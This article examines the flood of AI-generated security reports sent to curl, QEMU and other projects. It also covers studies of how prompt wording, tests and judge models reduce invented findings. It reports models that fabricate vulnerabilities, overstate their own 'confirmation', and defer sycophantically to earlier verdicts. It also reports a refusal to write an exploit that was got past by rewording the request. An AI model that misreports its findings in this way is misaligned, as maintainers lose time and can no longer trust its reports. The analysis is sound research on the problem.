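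The report looked plausible at first. It was in proper English, included a proposed fix, and came from a sender with a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the overflow, then asked the sender where it was. After several more questions and invented answers, he closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies but could not be certain.

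He also warned against rejecting reports just because they sound like AI. Some people use a model to translate or polish a report about a flaw they found themselves, and the flaw may be real.

### Confirmed reports fall from 15% to 5%

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two security reports a week. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities by early July, and about 20% were AI slop.

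The reports that the team recognized as AI slop explain only part of the drop. Without them, five in 80 reports would have been genuine, or about 6%, still far below the earlier 15%. Stenberg wrote that the project was also getting more "human slop", meaning worthless reports that did not obviously come from a model, though he often suspected AI there too. Bogus reports written with AI could therefore have made up well over 20% of all reports, but nobody can say how much more.

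Three or four members of the seven-person security team examined each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, so a single report could take 1.5 to 12 hours of work. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours reading reports for each vulnerability, before anyone began to fix it. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he noted that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it. In the week before he wrote the post, the team had dealt with eight bad reports.

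The post lists 21 reports that he considered AI slop. Six of the titles mention a buffer overflow, and two of those name `strcpy`. One report concerns a test server that curl's developers use to check their own code and that ordinary users never run.

### Questions, bans and ridicule

In May 2025 Stenberg announced two measures, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Anyone submitting a report now had to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the text, and the team would immediately ban anyone who sent AI slop. Stenberg said the project had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help, and he compared the reports to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a server with requests. Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025), an interview with him that month, makes the same comparison.

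The question about AI gave senders who had not checked their findings a reason to answer "no", because anyone who answered "yes" could expect follow-up questions checking that a human understood the report.

Bans did not work well either. Stenberg wrote in July that a banned newcomer could open another account, and that a thousand others would replace anyone who left. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation after a rejected report, but this deters only people who have a reputation to lose.

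The project also tried to embarrass senders by publishing their bogus reports and the discussions that followed. In a later notice, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, it threatened to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting the team's time. But some senders would not have thought the warning applied to them. Stenberg believed that many sincerely thought they were helping, because AI marketing had misled them about what the tools could do.

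### The end of the bounty

On daniel.haxx.se, Daniel Stenberg writes that cURL's bug bounty began to decline in the second half of 2024 and declined much faster in 2025. In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he describes the bad reports in January 2026 as part of a trend that had lasted about two years.

At the end of that month curl stopped paying for reports. According to the new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The program had worked for years, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

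By then AI had also helped curl. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, in the month the bounty ended Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. Eight months earlier he had known of none. Skilled people were already getting useful results from language models while others used them to produce nonsense reports.

curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg calls this move a mistake. GitHub emailed the full text of each confidential report, gave the team no way to discuss a report without the sender seeing it, and did not let them publish invalid reports. It also had no labels for security reports, so the team could not mark and count the bogus ones. On March 1, 2026, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

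The number of reports had fallen substantially in the meantime. Stenberg did not know whether this was because the payments had ended or because the address had changed, which some senders might not have noticed yet.

### Better reports, and too many of them

The curl project started to receive better security reports. In early April, Stenberg wrote that the "AI slop tsunami" had become a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that there was less slop, that many of the reports were really good, and that he was spending hours a day on them.

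Good reports did not always describe vulnerabilities. In *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, a message to curl's mailing list, Stenberg counted seven new reports, of which the team confirmed one. Many recent reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. He said that about 15% to 16% of that month's reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and about a third were other real bugs. The confirmation rate was therefore back to its level before the wave of AI slop, while the share of reports that described a real problem had risen from about a third to about half.

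In late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to *curl up 2026 summary*. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project, and *Daniel's week* of June 5, 2026, reported thirteen.

A true report can take more work than a false one. Once the team agrees that a flaw is real, someone has to judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out which version introduced it, and write a public advisory. Stenberg said he was spending almost all his days on this and that his wife had, for the first time, expressed concern about his hours. The flaws were mostly minor. When he wrote, the last one curl had rated high severity dated from October 2023.

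Made-up reports to curl had been practically gone since spring, according to posts from October and November 2026 collected in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, although all of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI to some extent. The reports often include a working reproducer, which used to be one of the hardest parts for a sender to write. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in about six years.

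### What Anthropic's tools found in curl

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not yet release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding vulnerabilities. Stenberg was promised access but never received it, so someone else who had access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the result on May 6.

A language model's scan of curl reported five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", though only the model had confirmed them. After several hours of checking, the curl team agreed with one and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives that described documented limitations of curl, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it had not classified as vulnerabilities, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found barely any false positives among them.

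He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. His result is only weak evidence about the model. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so few easy bugs were left, and five findings are too few for a reliable rate. Reviewers judged 91% of findings real in Anthropic's open-source scan, but that rate is not comparable with his. It covers only findings that the model had rated high or critical, and security firms may be more willing than maintainers to call something a vulnerability.

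Anthropic later offered a service called OSS Scanner, which searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities and sends the results to their maintainers. On November 5 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. By the time Stenberg wrote about the 45 claims, the team had assessed them all. Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were real bugs with too little effect on security to count as vulnerabilities, and three were not bugs. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and the proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

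The table shows how curl's reviewers classified the reports at different times.

| Reports | Vulnerabilities | Other real bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 415 bounty reports, 2019 to January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| 5 vulnerabilities claimed by Mythos, May 2026 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 45 vulnerabilities claimed by OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The curl team had decided to raise its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 bugs in the last row might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Bugs and vulnerabilities are also hard to distinguish consistently. In *Daniel's week* of April 18, 2026, Stenberg wrote that he had confirmed a vulnerability one Friday and then decided that it was only a bug.

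OSS Scanner also found one very serious flaw. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to report that a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already freed, and could in principle run its own code on the user's computer. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release schedule by two weeks. On the page *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time and praises the report and its reproducer. A maintainer who ignored all AI-generated reports because most are trivial would have missed it.

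### Crowded lists and neglected code

Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026, mainly because of duplicate reports. People who use similar tools on the same code tend to find the same bugs. If 30 people search a file and each has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the maintainers will receive six reports of it on average. They have to understand each report well enough to see that it describes the same flaw, and the last five don't make the software any safer. Duplicates accumulate in the same way when a model tends to repeat a false finding.

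GitHub has itself received a flood of reports that showed no security impact. Stenberg describes a similar trend at curl. In the posts collected under *Scrutinize our assessments*, he writes that models now try unlikely combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would use the combination, or the problem would occur every time, so a developer would notice it immediately. These reports resemble the ones with fabricated preconditions, except that the bug exists. The curl team cannot ignore the minor bugs that do count as vulnerabilities, because somebody else could then appeal and get a CVE number assigned.

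The developers of QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware so that one machine can run software made for another, were still receiving bogus reports in September 2026. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) says that accounts with no other activity had repeatedly filled the project's bug tracker with AI slop. One user filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Bogus reports had become harder to recognize, and the developers debated how much effort to put into suspicious reports, because one might describe a real vulnerability.

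One QEMU report is nearly 4,000 words long and comes with its own test program. It concerns migration, in which QEMU moves a running virtual machine to another computer by sending its state as a stream of data. Bennée could work out that tampering with the stream makes the receiving program stop, but not whether this was a serious security problem, and thought an expert in migration would have to decide. The one person qualified to judge such a report may need an hour just to read it, even though a model can write it in minutes.

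The size of the software may also matter. QEMU has at least five million lines of code, and only about two thirds of it has maintainers who can actively look after it. Nearly half of the open confidential issues concern code without enough maintainers. The project's developers have sorted these issues, but probably nobody will fix them. Many may be correct, but parts of QEMU were never meant to withstand an attacker, so a flaw there may not endanger anyone who uses the software as intended.

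Stenberg was writing only about curl when he said the slop was gone, and QEMU's experience seems to differ. QEMU might attract different senders, or its size might make it harder for its developers to tell true reports from false ones. Bennée doesn't say what share of the reports were wrong, so nobody can compare the two projects directly.

### Pull requests are a separate problem

News reports often discuss AI-written vulnerability reports together with AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A maintainer can reject an unwanted change without showing that anything in it is false, but dismissing a vulnerability report means deciding that users are not in danger.

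For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests whose title or label marked them as slop. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. Maintainers had accepted only 11 of them. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six and a half hours.

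The number of changes that projects rejected and called "slop" rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, and it stayed above 325 in each of the next two months. These counts are a lower bound, because many projects probably reject such changes without using the word. Two repositories, Hugging Face's transformers and the Python library click, account for 42% of the total. Some of the increase may come from the word's growing popularity.

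Two of the results help explain why curl's measures failed. Only 14% of the senders said from the start that they had used AI, and another 1.6% admitted it when a maintainer asked. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 different people, most of whom sent just one. Even if every project had banned each sender after the first pull request, and no one had opened a new account, the bans would have prevented at most 712 pull requests, or 40%. This fits Stenberg's impression that a thousand others would replace anyone he banned, though senders of vulnerability reports may behave differently.

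The study contains little evidence of invented bugs. Maintainers described 46 of the pull requests as speculative, meaning the changes fixed a fault that never occurs in practice or added a feature nobody had discussed. They rejected another 64 because the proposed fix did not solve the underlying problem. But they gave no reason for rejecting 439 others, so the true numbers could be higher.

### How much do presupposing prompts explain?

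Hardly anyone who sends a vulnerability report includes the prompt. The report about CVE-2023-38545 is a rare exception, but accounts of the prompt differ. Stenberg wrote on social media that someone had asked Bard "to find a vulnerability" and that it had made one up. But shelldoit described searching Bard for information about a vulnerability that curl had already announced. In that account, shelldoit also assumed there was a flaw, but the flaw existed and Bard invented the details, so the case provides little evidence about models that report bugs in sound code.

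Stenberg attributed the false reports more to the people sending them than to how they worded their prompts. In his first post, he blamed the chance of a reward, which attracts "luck seekers", and the easy access to powerful models. He thought even a little human checking would greatly improve the results. In his slides for the FOSDEM conference in February 2026, he described it as "super easy" to ask a model for a security problem to report, at almost no cost. His point was that anyone can make such a request as often as they like, though the request also presupposes a bug.

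These causes multiply each other. Suppose that people run $N$ searches of a project, that each search produces $f$ false findings on average, and that senders submit a share $s$ of those findings without checking them. The project then receives

$$B = N \times f \times s$$

bogus reports. The wording of the prompt mainly affects $f$. Cheap models raise $N$, a bounty can raise both $N$ and $s$, and senders who can't read the code raise $s$. Halving any one of the three halves the number of bogus reports, so it makes no sense to assign, say, 30% of the flood to the prompts and 50% to the money.

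The experiments on wording give a rough idea of how much $f$ can change. In the tests by Shahriar and colleagues, the violation-seeking instruction raised the false-positive rate on patched functions by a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and only about 1.1 for GPT 5.2. If curl's senders had all used such an instruction and then switched to a neutral question, these factors imply that bogus reports would have fallen by between 8% and 57%, depending on the model. Most of the bogus reports would have remained for models that flag nearly everything with either wording.

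The effect could be larger in practice, because a chat window, unlike the form in those tests, has no field for "not vulnerable". Someone who asks for "a security problem to report" and is told there are none can also keep asking until the model produces one. Each repeated request counts as another search, so the sender's persistence affects $N$.

The end of curl's bounty can't show whether money had attracted the bogus reports, because too much else changed at the same time. Reports fell when the payments stopped, and the bogus ones did not return when curl went back to HackerOne without rewards, which is consistent with the money explanation. But Stenberg dates the improvement in quality to around March 2026, and Bennée saw reports to QEMU increase sharply in the same month, which he attributes to more capable models. Better tools that test their own findings could have ended most of the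 invented vulnerabilities even if curl had kept paying.

Money can't fully explain the false reports, because unwanted pull requests, which normally earn nothing, multiplied during the same months. Prompts that presuppose a hidden bug can't explain most of those pull requests either, since two thirds of them linked to an issue that somebody had already reported. People who want to contribute, or to be seen contributing, can now do so with very little effort.

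Asking for vulnerabilities may still affect reports that describe real bugs. Stenberg found the 45 reports from OSS Scanner high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. A tool told to find vulnerabilities might present a minor bug as one, much as a model told to find violations flags more code. However, the tool also reported 23 bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, so it could distinguish between the two in some cases. Stenberg points out that human reporters also find it hard to judge when a bug is a vulnerability.

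No published study has measured how much each cause contributes. Researchers could start with curl's bogus reports, which are public and often name the supposedly flawed function. They could show each function to a model with a neutral question and with one that presupposes a flaw, and count how often the same invented flaw appears. This would estimate $f$ on code that people really searched, although some models behind the early reports, such as the original Bard, may no longer be available. To estimate $s$, researchers would have to ask the senders what they did between reading the model's answer and submitting it.

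## What reduces invented findings, and what it costs

People can filter a model's findings at several points before any reach a maintainer. Asking a more careful question removes true and false findings at about the same rate. Running the code removes mostly false ones, but this works only for flaws that a test can trigger.

### A more careful question

Asking a neutral question instead of telling the model to look for violations takes no extra resources. In tests by Shahriar and colleagues, this lowered the false-positive rate by about 20 percentage points on average, but it also lowered recall by about 16. It helped little with models that flag nearly everything, such as GPT 5.2.

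Neither of the two main wording experiments separately tested the effect of explicitly telling a model that it may answer "none found". Both gave the models a field for answering "no", and several models still flagged more than 80% of the patched code, so permission alone can't be enough. Explicit permission may matter more in a chat window, which has no such field.

A sentence about the harm of false alarms has a much stronger effect. The table shows the results when Shahriar and colleagues put one before the neutral question. Falls are in percentage points, and values marked as approximate come from the published recall and precision.

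| Model | Fall in recall | Fall in false-positive rate | Precision, neutral | Precision, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 41.6 | 42.5 | 51.4% | 60.5% |
| LLaMA 4 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 50.1% | 48.9% |
| Mistral 3 | 30.7 | 40.5 | 49.4% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 22.6 | 26.0 | 50.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 21.0 | 18.9 | 51.1% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6 | 14.8 | 53.5% | 52.4% |
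| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.1 | ≈ 13 | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 54.0% | 54.6% |

Precision rose for four models and fell for the other four. DeepSeek lost 37% of its true flags and 39% of its false ones, so throwing away 38% of its flags at random would have worked almost as well.

Even so, the trade can be worth making in a real repository, where sound functions vastly outnumber vulnerable ones. At DeepSeek's rates, in a set of 1,000 functions with five vulnerable ones, the sentence reduces the false flags from 278 to 170 and the true ones from 1.6 to 1.0. At 15 minutes per flag, a team saves about 45 hours of reading for each additional vulnerability it misses. That might be acceptable for a hobby project, but probably not for a bank. Precision stays at about 0.6%, so each remaining flag is about as likely to be false as before.

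Alexopoulos and colleagues found that a prompt could reduce false reports from two newer models without reducing the share of recorded flaws they correctly identified. The prompt stated that someone had reviewed the file and found it free of a named type of flaw. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 22 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable files and 41 points fewer of the patched ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 7 and 17 points fewer. The remaining flags on vulnerable files were more often about the right flaw, so Opus identified the recorded flaw in about 55% of these files, compared with 52% under the neutral prompt, and Sonnet did so in 44%, compared with 41%.

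However, that prompt named the type of flaw and the neutral prompt did not, so part of the benefit may come from telling the models what to look for. The same prompt also led GPT-4o-mini to flag only nine of the 247 vulnerable files, though the model explained eight of the nine correctly. Anyone planning to use such a prompt should first test it on known vulnerabilities with their chosen model.

Sometimes the suggestion comes from text that accompanies the code, such as the description of a proposed change. A user can tell the model to ignore that text or can delete it. Shahriar and colleagues tested instructions to ignore reassuring text that had caused models to miss vulnerabilities they previously detected. With the stronger instruction, the share missed fell from 45% to 6% for Gemini and from 93% to 49% for DeepSeek, but rose from 16% to 25% for Claude. Deleting the text worked better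 for Alexopoulos and colleagues, restoring detection in every affected case, but the reviewer then loses any explanation of the change's purpose. Both tests measured missed flaws, so they don't show how well either option prevents the false reports that an alarming description can cause.

### When a presupposing question is useful

Anthropic's researchers use a prompt that assumes the program has a vulnerability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the program and its source code. It looks for possible vulnerabilities in the code and runs the program to test them, adding debugging code where necessary. It then either reports that there is no bug or submits a bug report with a proof of concept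 and steps to reproduce the problem.

The prompt therefore asks for a bug, but the procedure accepts "none" as an answer and requires more than an explanation for anything else. Under these conditions a low threshold is an advantage. Suppose that checking a candidate costs $c$, that a confirmed vulnerability is worth $V$ to the people searching, and that the check is reliable. A candidate with probability $p$ of being real is worth checking when

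$$pV > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{V}$$

If a confirmed vulnerability is worth $5,000 and a person needs $25 worth of time to check a candidate, only candidates with a probability above 0.5% are worth checking. If an automatic test costs $1, the threshold falls to 0.02%. A search that sends its candidates to the automatic test can therefore include ones that would waste a person's time, and a prompt that makes the model report possible bugs more readily produces more candidates to test.

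Cloudflare (2026), in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us*, makes the same argument from experience. Cloudflare runs internet infrastructure and was one of the companies that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview. Its engineers write, "Ask a model to find bugs, and it will find them", whether or not the code has any. They consider this a reasonable bias for exploring code but "ruinous" for a list that people have to work through. They tune their search to over-report so that it misses less, then run several checks on the findings before people see them.

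They also avoid broadly asking a model to find vulnerabilities in a repository, because it then loses focus. They assign each agent one kind of attack to look for in a limited part of the code, and tell it where untrusted data enters. A request to look for command injection in one function still prompts the model to find a fault, but the resulting claim is specific enough to test.

Carlini and colleagues narrow the search differently, by having the model first rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, then starting with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses data from the internet might get a 5. If the ratings are at all accurate, this raises the base rate of bugs among the files the agents search first, which improves precision even if the model's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. However,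 the agents may never reach a flaw in a low-rated file.

About 1,000 search runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost almost $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, or a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the most serious one cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

### Evidence before the verdict

Another remedy is to make the model gather evidence before it decides. Shahriar and colleagues had their models do the reverse.

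*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* tested an evidence-first prompt on two small models that looked for code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design. The prompt repeated the user's claim that the code was clean, but told the model to treat it as "an unverified external claim". The model then had to go through a checklist of signs and count them. No signs meant no smell, one or two weak signs meant a minor smell, and two or more clear signs meant a major one.

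The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from those under the neutral prompt, first for the three ordinary misleading prompts and then for the evidence-first prompt. The last two columns show precision and recall under the evidence-first prompt.

| Smell | Model | Changed, misleading | Changed, evidence first | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | Qwen2.5 | 47–51 | 16 | 46% | 56% |
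| Blob | Llama 3.1 | 43–48 | 13 | 59% | 43% |
| Feature envy | Qwen2.5 | 73 | 20 | 35% | 39% |
| Feature envy | Llama 3.1 | 66–70 | 18 | 74% | 59% |
| Data class | Qwen2.5 | 62–64 | 46 | 18% | 35% |
| Data class | Llama 3.1 | 58–61 | 42 | 53% | 52% |
| Long method | Qwen2.5 | 41–53 | 27 | 64% | 63% |
| Long method | Llama 3.1 | 38–50 | 22 | 69% | 56% |

(A blob is a class with too many responsibilities, and a data class holds data but does little with it.)

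The evidence-first prompt made verdicts more stable for every combination of model and code smell. The paper gives the new rate of changed verdicts as 12% to 26%, but that range leaves out data classes, where more than 40% of verdicts still changed. Recall also recovered, with Qwen finding 39% of the real cases of feature envy, up from none under the misleading prompts.

The prompt's effect on false alarms is much less clear. All the misleading prompts described the code as clean, so the main problem to overcome was missed smells. The paper doesn't report precision under the neutral prompt, so we can't tell whether gathering evidence produces fewer false flags than a plain question. Between 26% and 82% of the flags were still wrong. Qwen's precision on data classes was 18%, about what picking samples at random would achieve, since about 20% of the samples contained that smell.

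The prompt also combined the warning about the user's claim, the checklist and the counting rule, and any one of them could be responsible for most of the improvement. The paper's "false alignment rate" is hard to interpret. The paper defines it as the share of misleading prompts for which the model wrongly agreed with the user. That share could not exceed about 19%, because the other samples really were clean, yet the published values reach 100%.

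A security version for `set_name` could require the model to quote the copy, say where `len` comes from, list every line that limits it, and name a caller that an attacker can influence before giving a verdict. But signs of poor design, such as a long method, are mostly visible in the code, whereas a vulnerability often depends on whether a check is missing, and that check may be in another file. A model that overlooks a check will also leave it out of the evidence.

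Results from vulnerability detection give little reason to expect that requiring evidence will greatly reduce false reports. Alexopoulos and colleagues required models to copy out the faulty code, and Pinzger and colleagues told agents to confirm each candidate with evidence, but the models and agents still produced many flags on patched code. The main benefit may be that specific claims are faster to refute. A reader can refute "no line limits `len`" in seconds by pointing to the line that does, but needs much longer to refute "this function is unsafe".

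### Why running the code helps

A model's verdict depends on the code, the prompt and what the model has learned. Rewording the prompt adds no facts about the code, so the model still has to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones using the same evidence.

Running the program provides new evidence. A model that missed the new check in `set_name` would predict an overflow in both versions, but a test with a 40-byte name would show that the patched version doesn't overflow.

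A test adds one more factor to Bayes' rule, alongside the base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. Let $t$ be the share of real findings that the test confirms and $u$ the share of false findings that it wrongly confirms. For a finding that passes the test,

$$\text{odds that it is real} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{t}{u}$$

In the example with 1,000 functions, a flag from DeepSeek multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by only 1.17 under the neutral question and by 1.01 under the violation-seeking wording. The example also assumes a test that confirms half of the real findings and one in 1,000 of the false ones. Passing that test multiplies the odds by 500, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the test.

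The values of $t$ and $u$ are invented, but for memory errors $u$ can be very small. AddressSanitizer checks a program's memory accesses while it runs and stops the program when one is invalid. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer makes them easy to verify. They report no false positives among the 112 Firefox reports or from several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg.

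A test can also confirm a true finding that looks false. Mythos Preview found a flaw in how OpenBSD handles acknowledgments of network data. To trigger it, an attacker has to send a number that is both below one value and above another, higher value, which seems impossible. But OpenBSD compared such numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the 32-bit result was negative. If the attacker's number is about $2^{31}$ away from the expected range, the subtraction overflows and both comparisons succeed. The system then writes through a null pointer and crashes. A reviewer who only read the report might well reject it, but crashing a test machine would be strong evidence that the flaw is real.

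### Tests for flaws that don't crash

Many flaws in web applications don't crash anything, so a tester has to confirm them another way. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, gives an example from Z-Push, a server that synchronizes email and calendars with phones. An AI agent identified a possible SQL injection because the login behaved strangely. XBOW's system then sent requests designed to change the response time and compared the results with response times for inputs known to be safe. It reported the flaw only after the timing difference proved consistent.

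A timing test for SQL injection usually inserts a database command that means "wait five seconds". The response takes five seconds longer if the database runs the command, and arrives at the normal speed if the database treats the text as ordinary data. One slow response could be due to a busy network, so the tester alternates between requests with and without the command. A delay that repeatedly appears only with the command is strong evidence that the database is running the attacker's text.

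XBOW also lists checks for whether a server contacts an outside address, whether a user can read data they shouldn't have access to, and what a real browser does with a page. All of these checks compare the claim with something the software did. XBOW publishes no error rates in this account, and a single successful case chosen by the vendor can't show how often the method fails.

### What tests miss

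Some logic flaws violate a rule that everyone knows. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview built an attack on the cryptography library wolfSSL that forges certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could use it to imitate a bank's website. Everyone agrees that a library shouldn't accept a forged certificate. But a test can't detect a breach of a company's own rules, such as those about who may see an invoice, unless someone supplies those rules.

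Other software is hard to run at all. A driver may need a rare device, and an old project may no longer compile. A failed test is thus weak evidence that the code is sound. If the test confirms half of all real flaws, a reported flaw with a 20% chance of being real still has an 11% chance after failing it. A team that discards every report without a proof of concept will lose some real vulnerabilities, probably more in unusual software than in a browser with good testing tools.

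The model may also refuse to write the test. Cloudflare reports that Mythos Preview confirmed several serious memory bugs, then declined to write an exploit to demonstrate them. It responded differently when the request was reworded. Cloudflare's version lacked the additional safeguards of public models, so ordinary users may encounter more refusals.

A successful test can also mislead, because a memory error is not always a vulnerability. The program that passed `set_name` a false length is an example. Carlini and colleagues write that tools such as AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". That is roughly right, but only about whether a memory error happened.

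Carlini and colleagues reported no false positives for memory errors when they used an automatic crash check. In Anthropic's larger scan of open-source projects, about 9% of the assessed findings were invalid. That scan also included other kinds of flaw, which may explain some of the difference.

### A second model as judge

Carlini and colleagues end their procedure by giving the bug report to another agent that runs the same model and asking, "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?" This wording makes a "yes" more likely, and models often defer to an earlier verdict, so the second agent could confirm a false report. That risk is smaller here because the report should already contain a working demonstration. The step mainly removes bugs that are real but trivial, such as those that affect one user in a million.

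Without a demonstration, the judge can only read the same code. Suppose a judge rejects 70% of false findings, so 30% survive. If half of the false findings instead rest on a mistake that both models make, such as misunderstanding a project's macro, that entire half survives and the total rises to 65%. The verification stage that Moutesidis tested multiplied the odds that a finding was real by about 1.6, which is useful but far less than a good test can achieve.

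Cloudflare tries to make the judge more independent. Its second agent uses a different model and prompt, rereads the code and tries to disprove the finding. It can't add findings of its own, so it can't replace one weak suspicion with another. Cloudflare's engineers found this far more effective than telling one agent to be careful, but they give no figures. As Anthropic's partner, Cloudflare also has an interest in the program's reputation.

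An instruction to disprove a finding also presumes that the finding is false, and a judge that follows it may reject real flaws. Deepseek-chat rejected nearly half of the true concerns it was given, even when it was asked only to verify them. Keeping rejected findings for a later test is safer than deleting them, but somebody has to store and eventually check them.

Cloudflare also asks separately whether the code has a bug and whether an attacker can reach it. For the patched `set_name`, one agent could report that `memcpy` reads too far if `len` is wrong. Another agent would then search the programs that use the function for a way that outside data could produce a wrong `len`. This search targets reports with fabricated preconditions, and Cloudflare considers it the most important stage. It requires access to all the programs that use the code, which a company has for its own software but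 an outside reporter may not.

### Rules for reporters

Maintainers can decide what a report must contain, even though they can't control how the reporter searched. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes a policy that GitHub introduced in May 2026. Reports must include a working proof of concept that shows how someone could exploit the flaw and what harm would follow, and reporters must validate findings made with AI before submitting them. If a report concerns something on GitHub's published list of ineligible problems, GitHub closes it as "Not Applicable", which can lower the reporter's reputation on HackerOne.

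This rule should stop reports like the one about curl's WebSocket code, whose sender could never have triggered the overflow. Help Net Security gives no figures on the effect. The rule is also becoming easier for careless reporters to meet, because models can now write test programs. In 2026 both curl and QEMU received reports that included a reproducer but described problems of little or no importance.

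A maintainer therefore has to check what the demonstration assumes. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, defnull recommends asking for a proof of the whole attack under realistic circumstances, or a real example of how the necessary conditions could arise. If the attack depends on an insecure configuration, the maintainer should check whether the defaults and documentation are safe. If it depends on an earlier break-in, the maintainer should judge its severity only by the harm it adds to what the break-in already allows.

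For the false length in `set_name`, the checklist would require the reporter, rather than the maintainer, to find a caller that an attacker can influence. A real flaw would then go unfixed if the reporter recognized the danger but couldn't trace it through a large program. The checklist comes from one maintainer's experience, and nobody has measured how many true and false reports it would reject.

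QEMU changed its process in June 2026 because the volunteer who handled its security email address could no longer keep up with the reports. Bennée explains that people now report vulnerabilities through the ordinary bug tracker and mark them confidential. More of the project's members can see and sort the reports, which spreads the work but also lets more people know about unfixed flaws. The developers are also experimenting with language models that send each report to the right person, though a human still has to assess it.

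Bennée asks reporters to say when they have used AI, cut speculation from the text, and write tests in QEMU's existing framework. He would also like them to propose a fix, since a patch is often easier to understand than a long description. If the patch rewrites half the program, the model has probably misunderstood the program. Torvalds likewise wants people who find Linux bugs with AI to read the documentation and write a patch.

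But a patch can create more work for the maintainer. Cloudflare let a model write its own fixes, and a few of them repaired the original bug but broke something else that the code depended on. A patch for an invented vulnerability changes sound code. One such patch sent to curl would have introduced the flaw it was supposed to remove.

Removing payments gives people less reason to submit guesses, although no one can tell from curl's experience how much this helps. The project also loses a way to thank people who spend days on a genuine flaw. According to Help Net Security, Stenberg expected curl's best reporters to continue without payment, but those who report to less famous projects may not.

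False reports also harm honest researchers. Shubham Shah, a security researcher and co-founder of Assetnote, said organizations were taking far longer to review legitimate reports. He said he could not see himself continuing to send original research to certain programs, some of which he had helped for a decade, if they treated him like someone with no record. Giving known reporters priority would help people like him, but it would make it harder for newcomers to get attention for a first real finding.

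Even if a filter removed every false report, maintainers would still have to deal with the real bugs. Anthropic estimated that, as of May 22, 2026, it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But several maintainers said they had no spare capacity, and some asked the company to send its findings more slowly.
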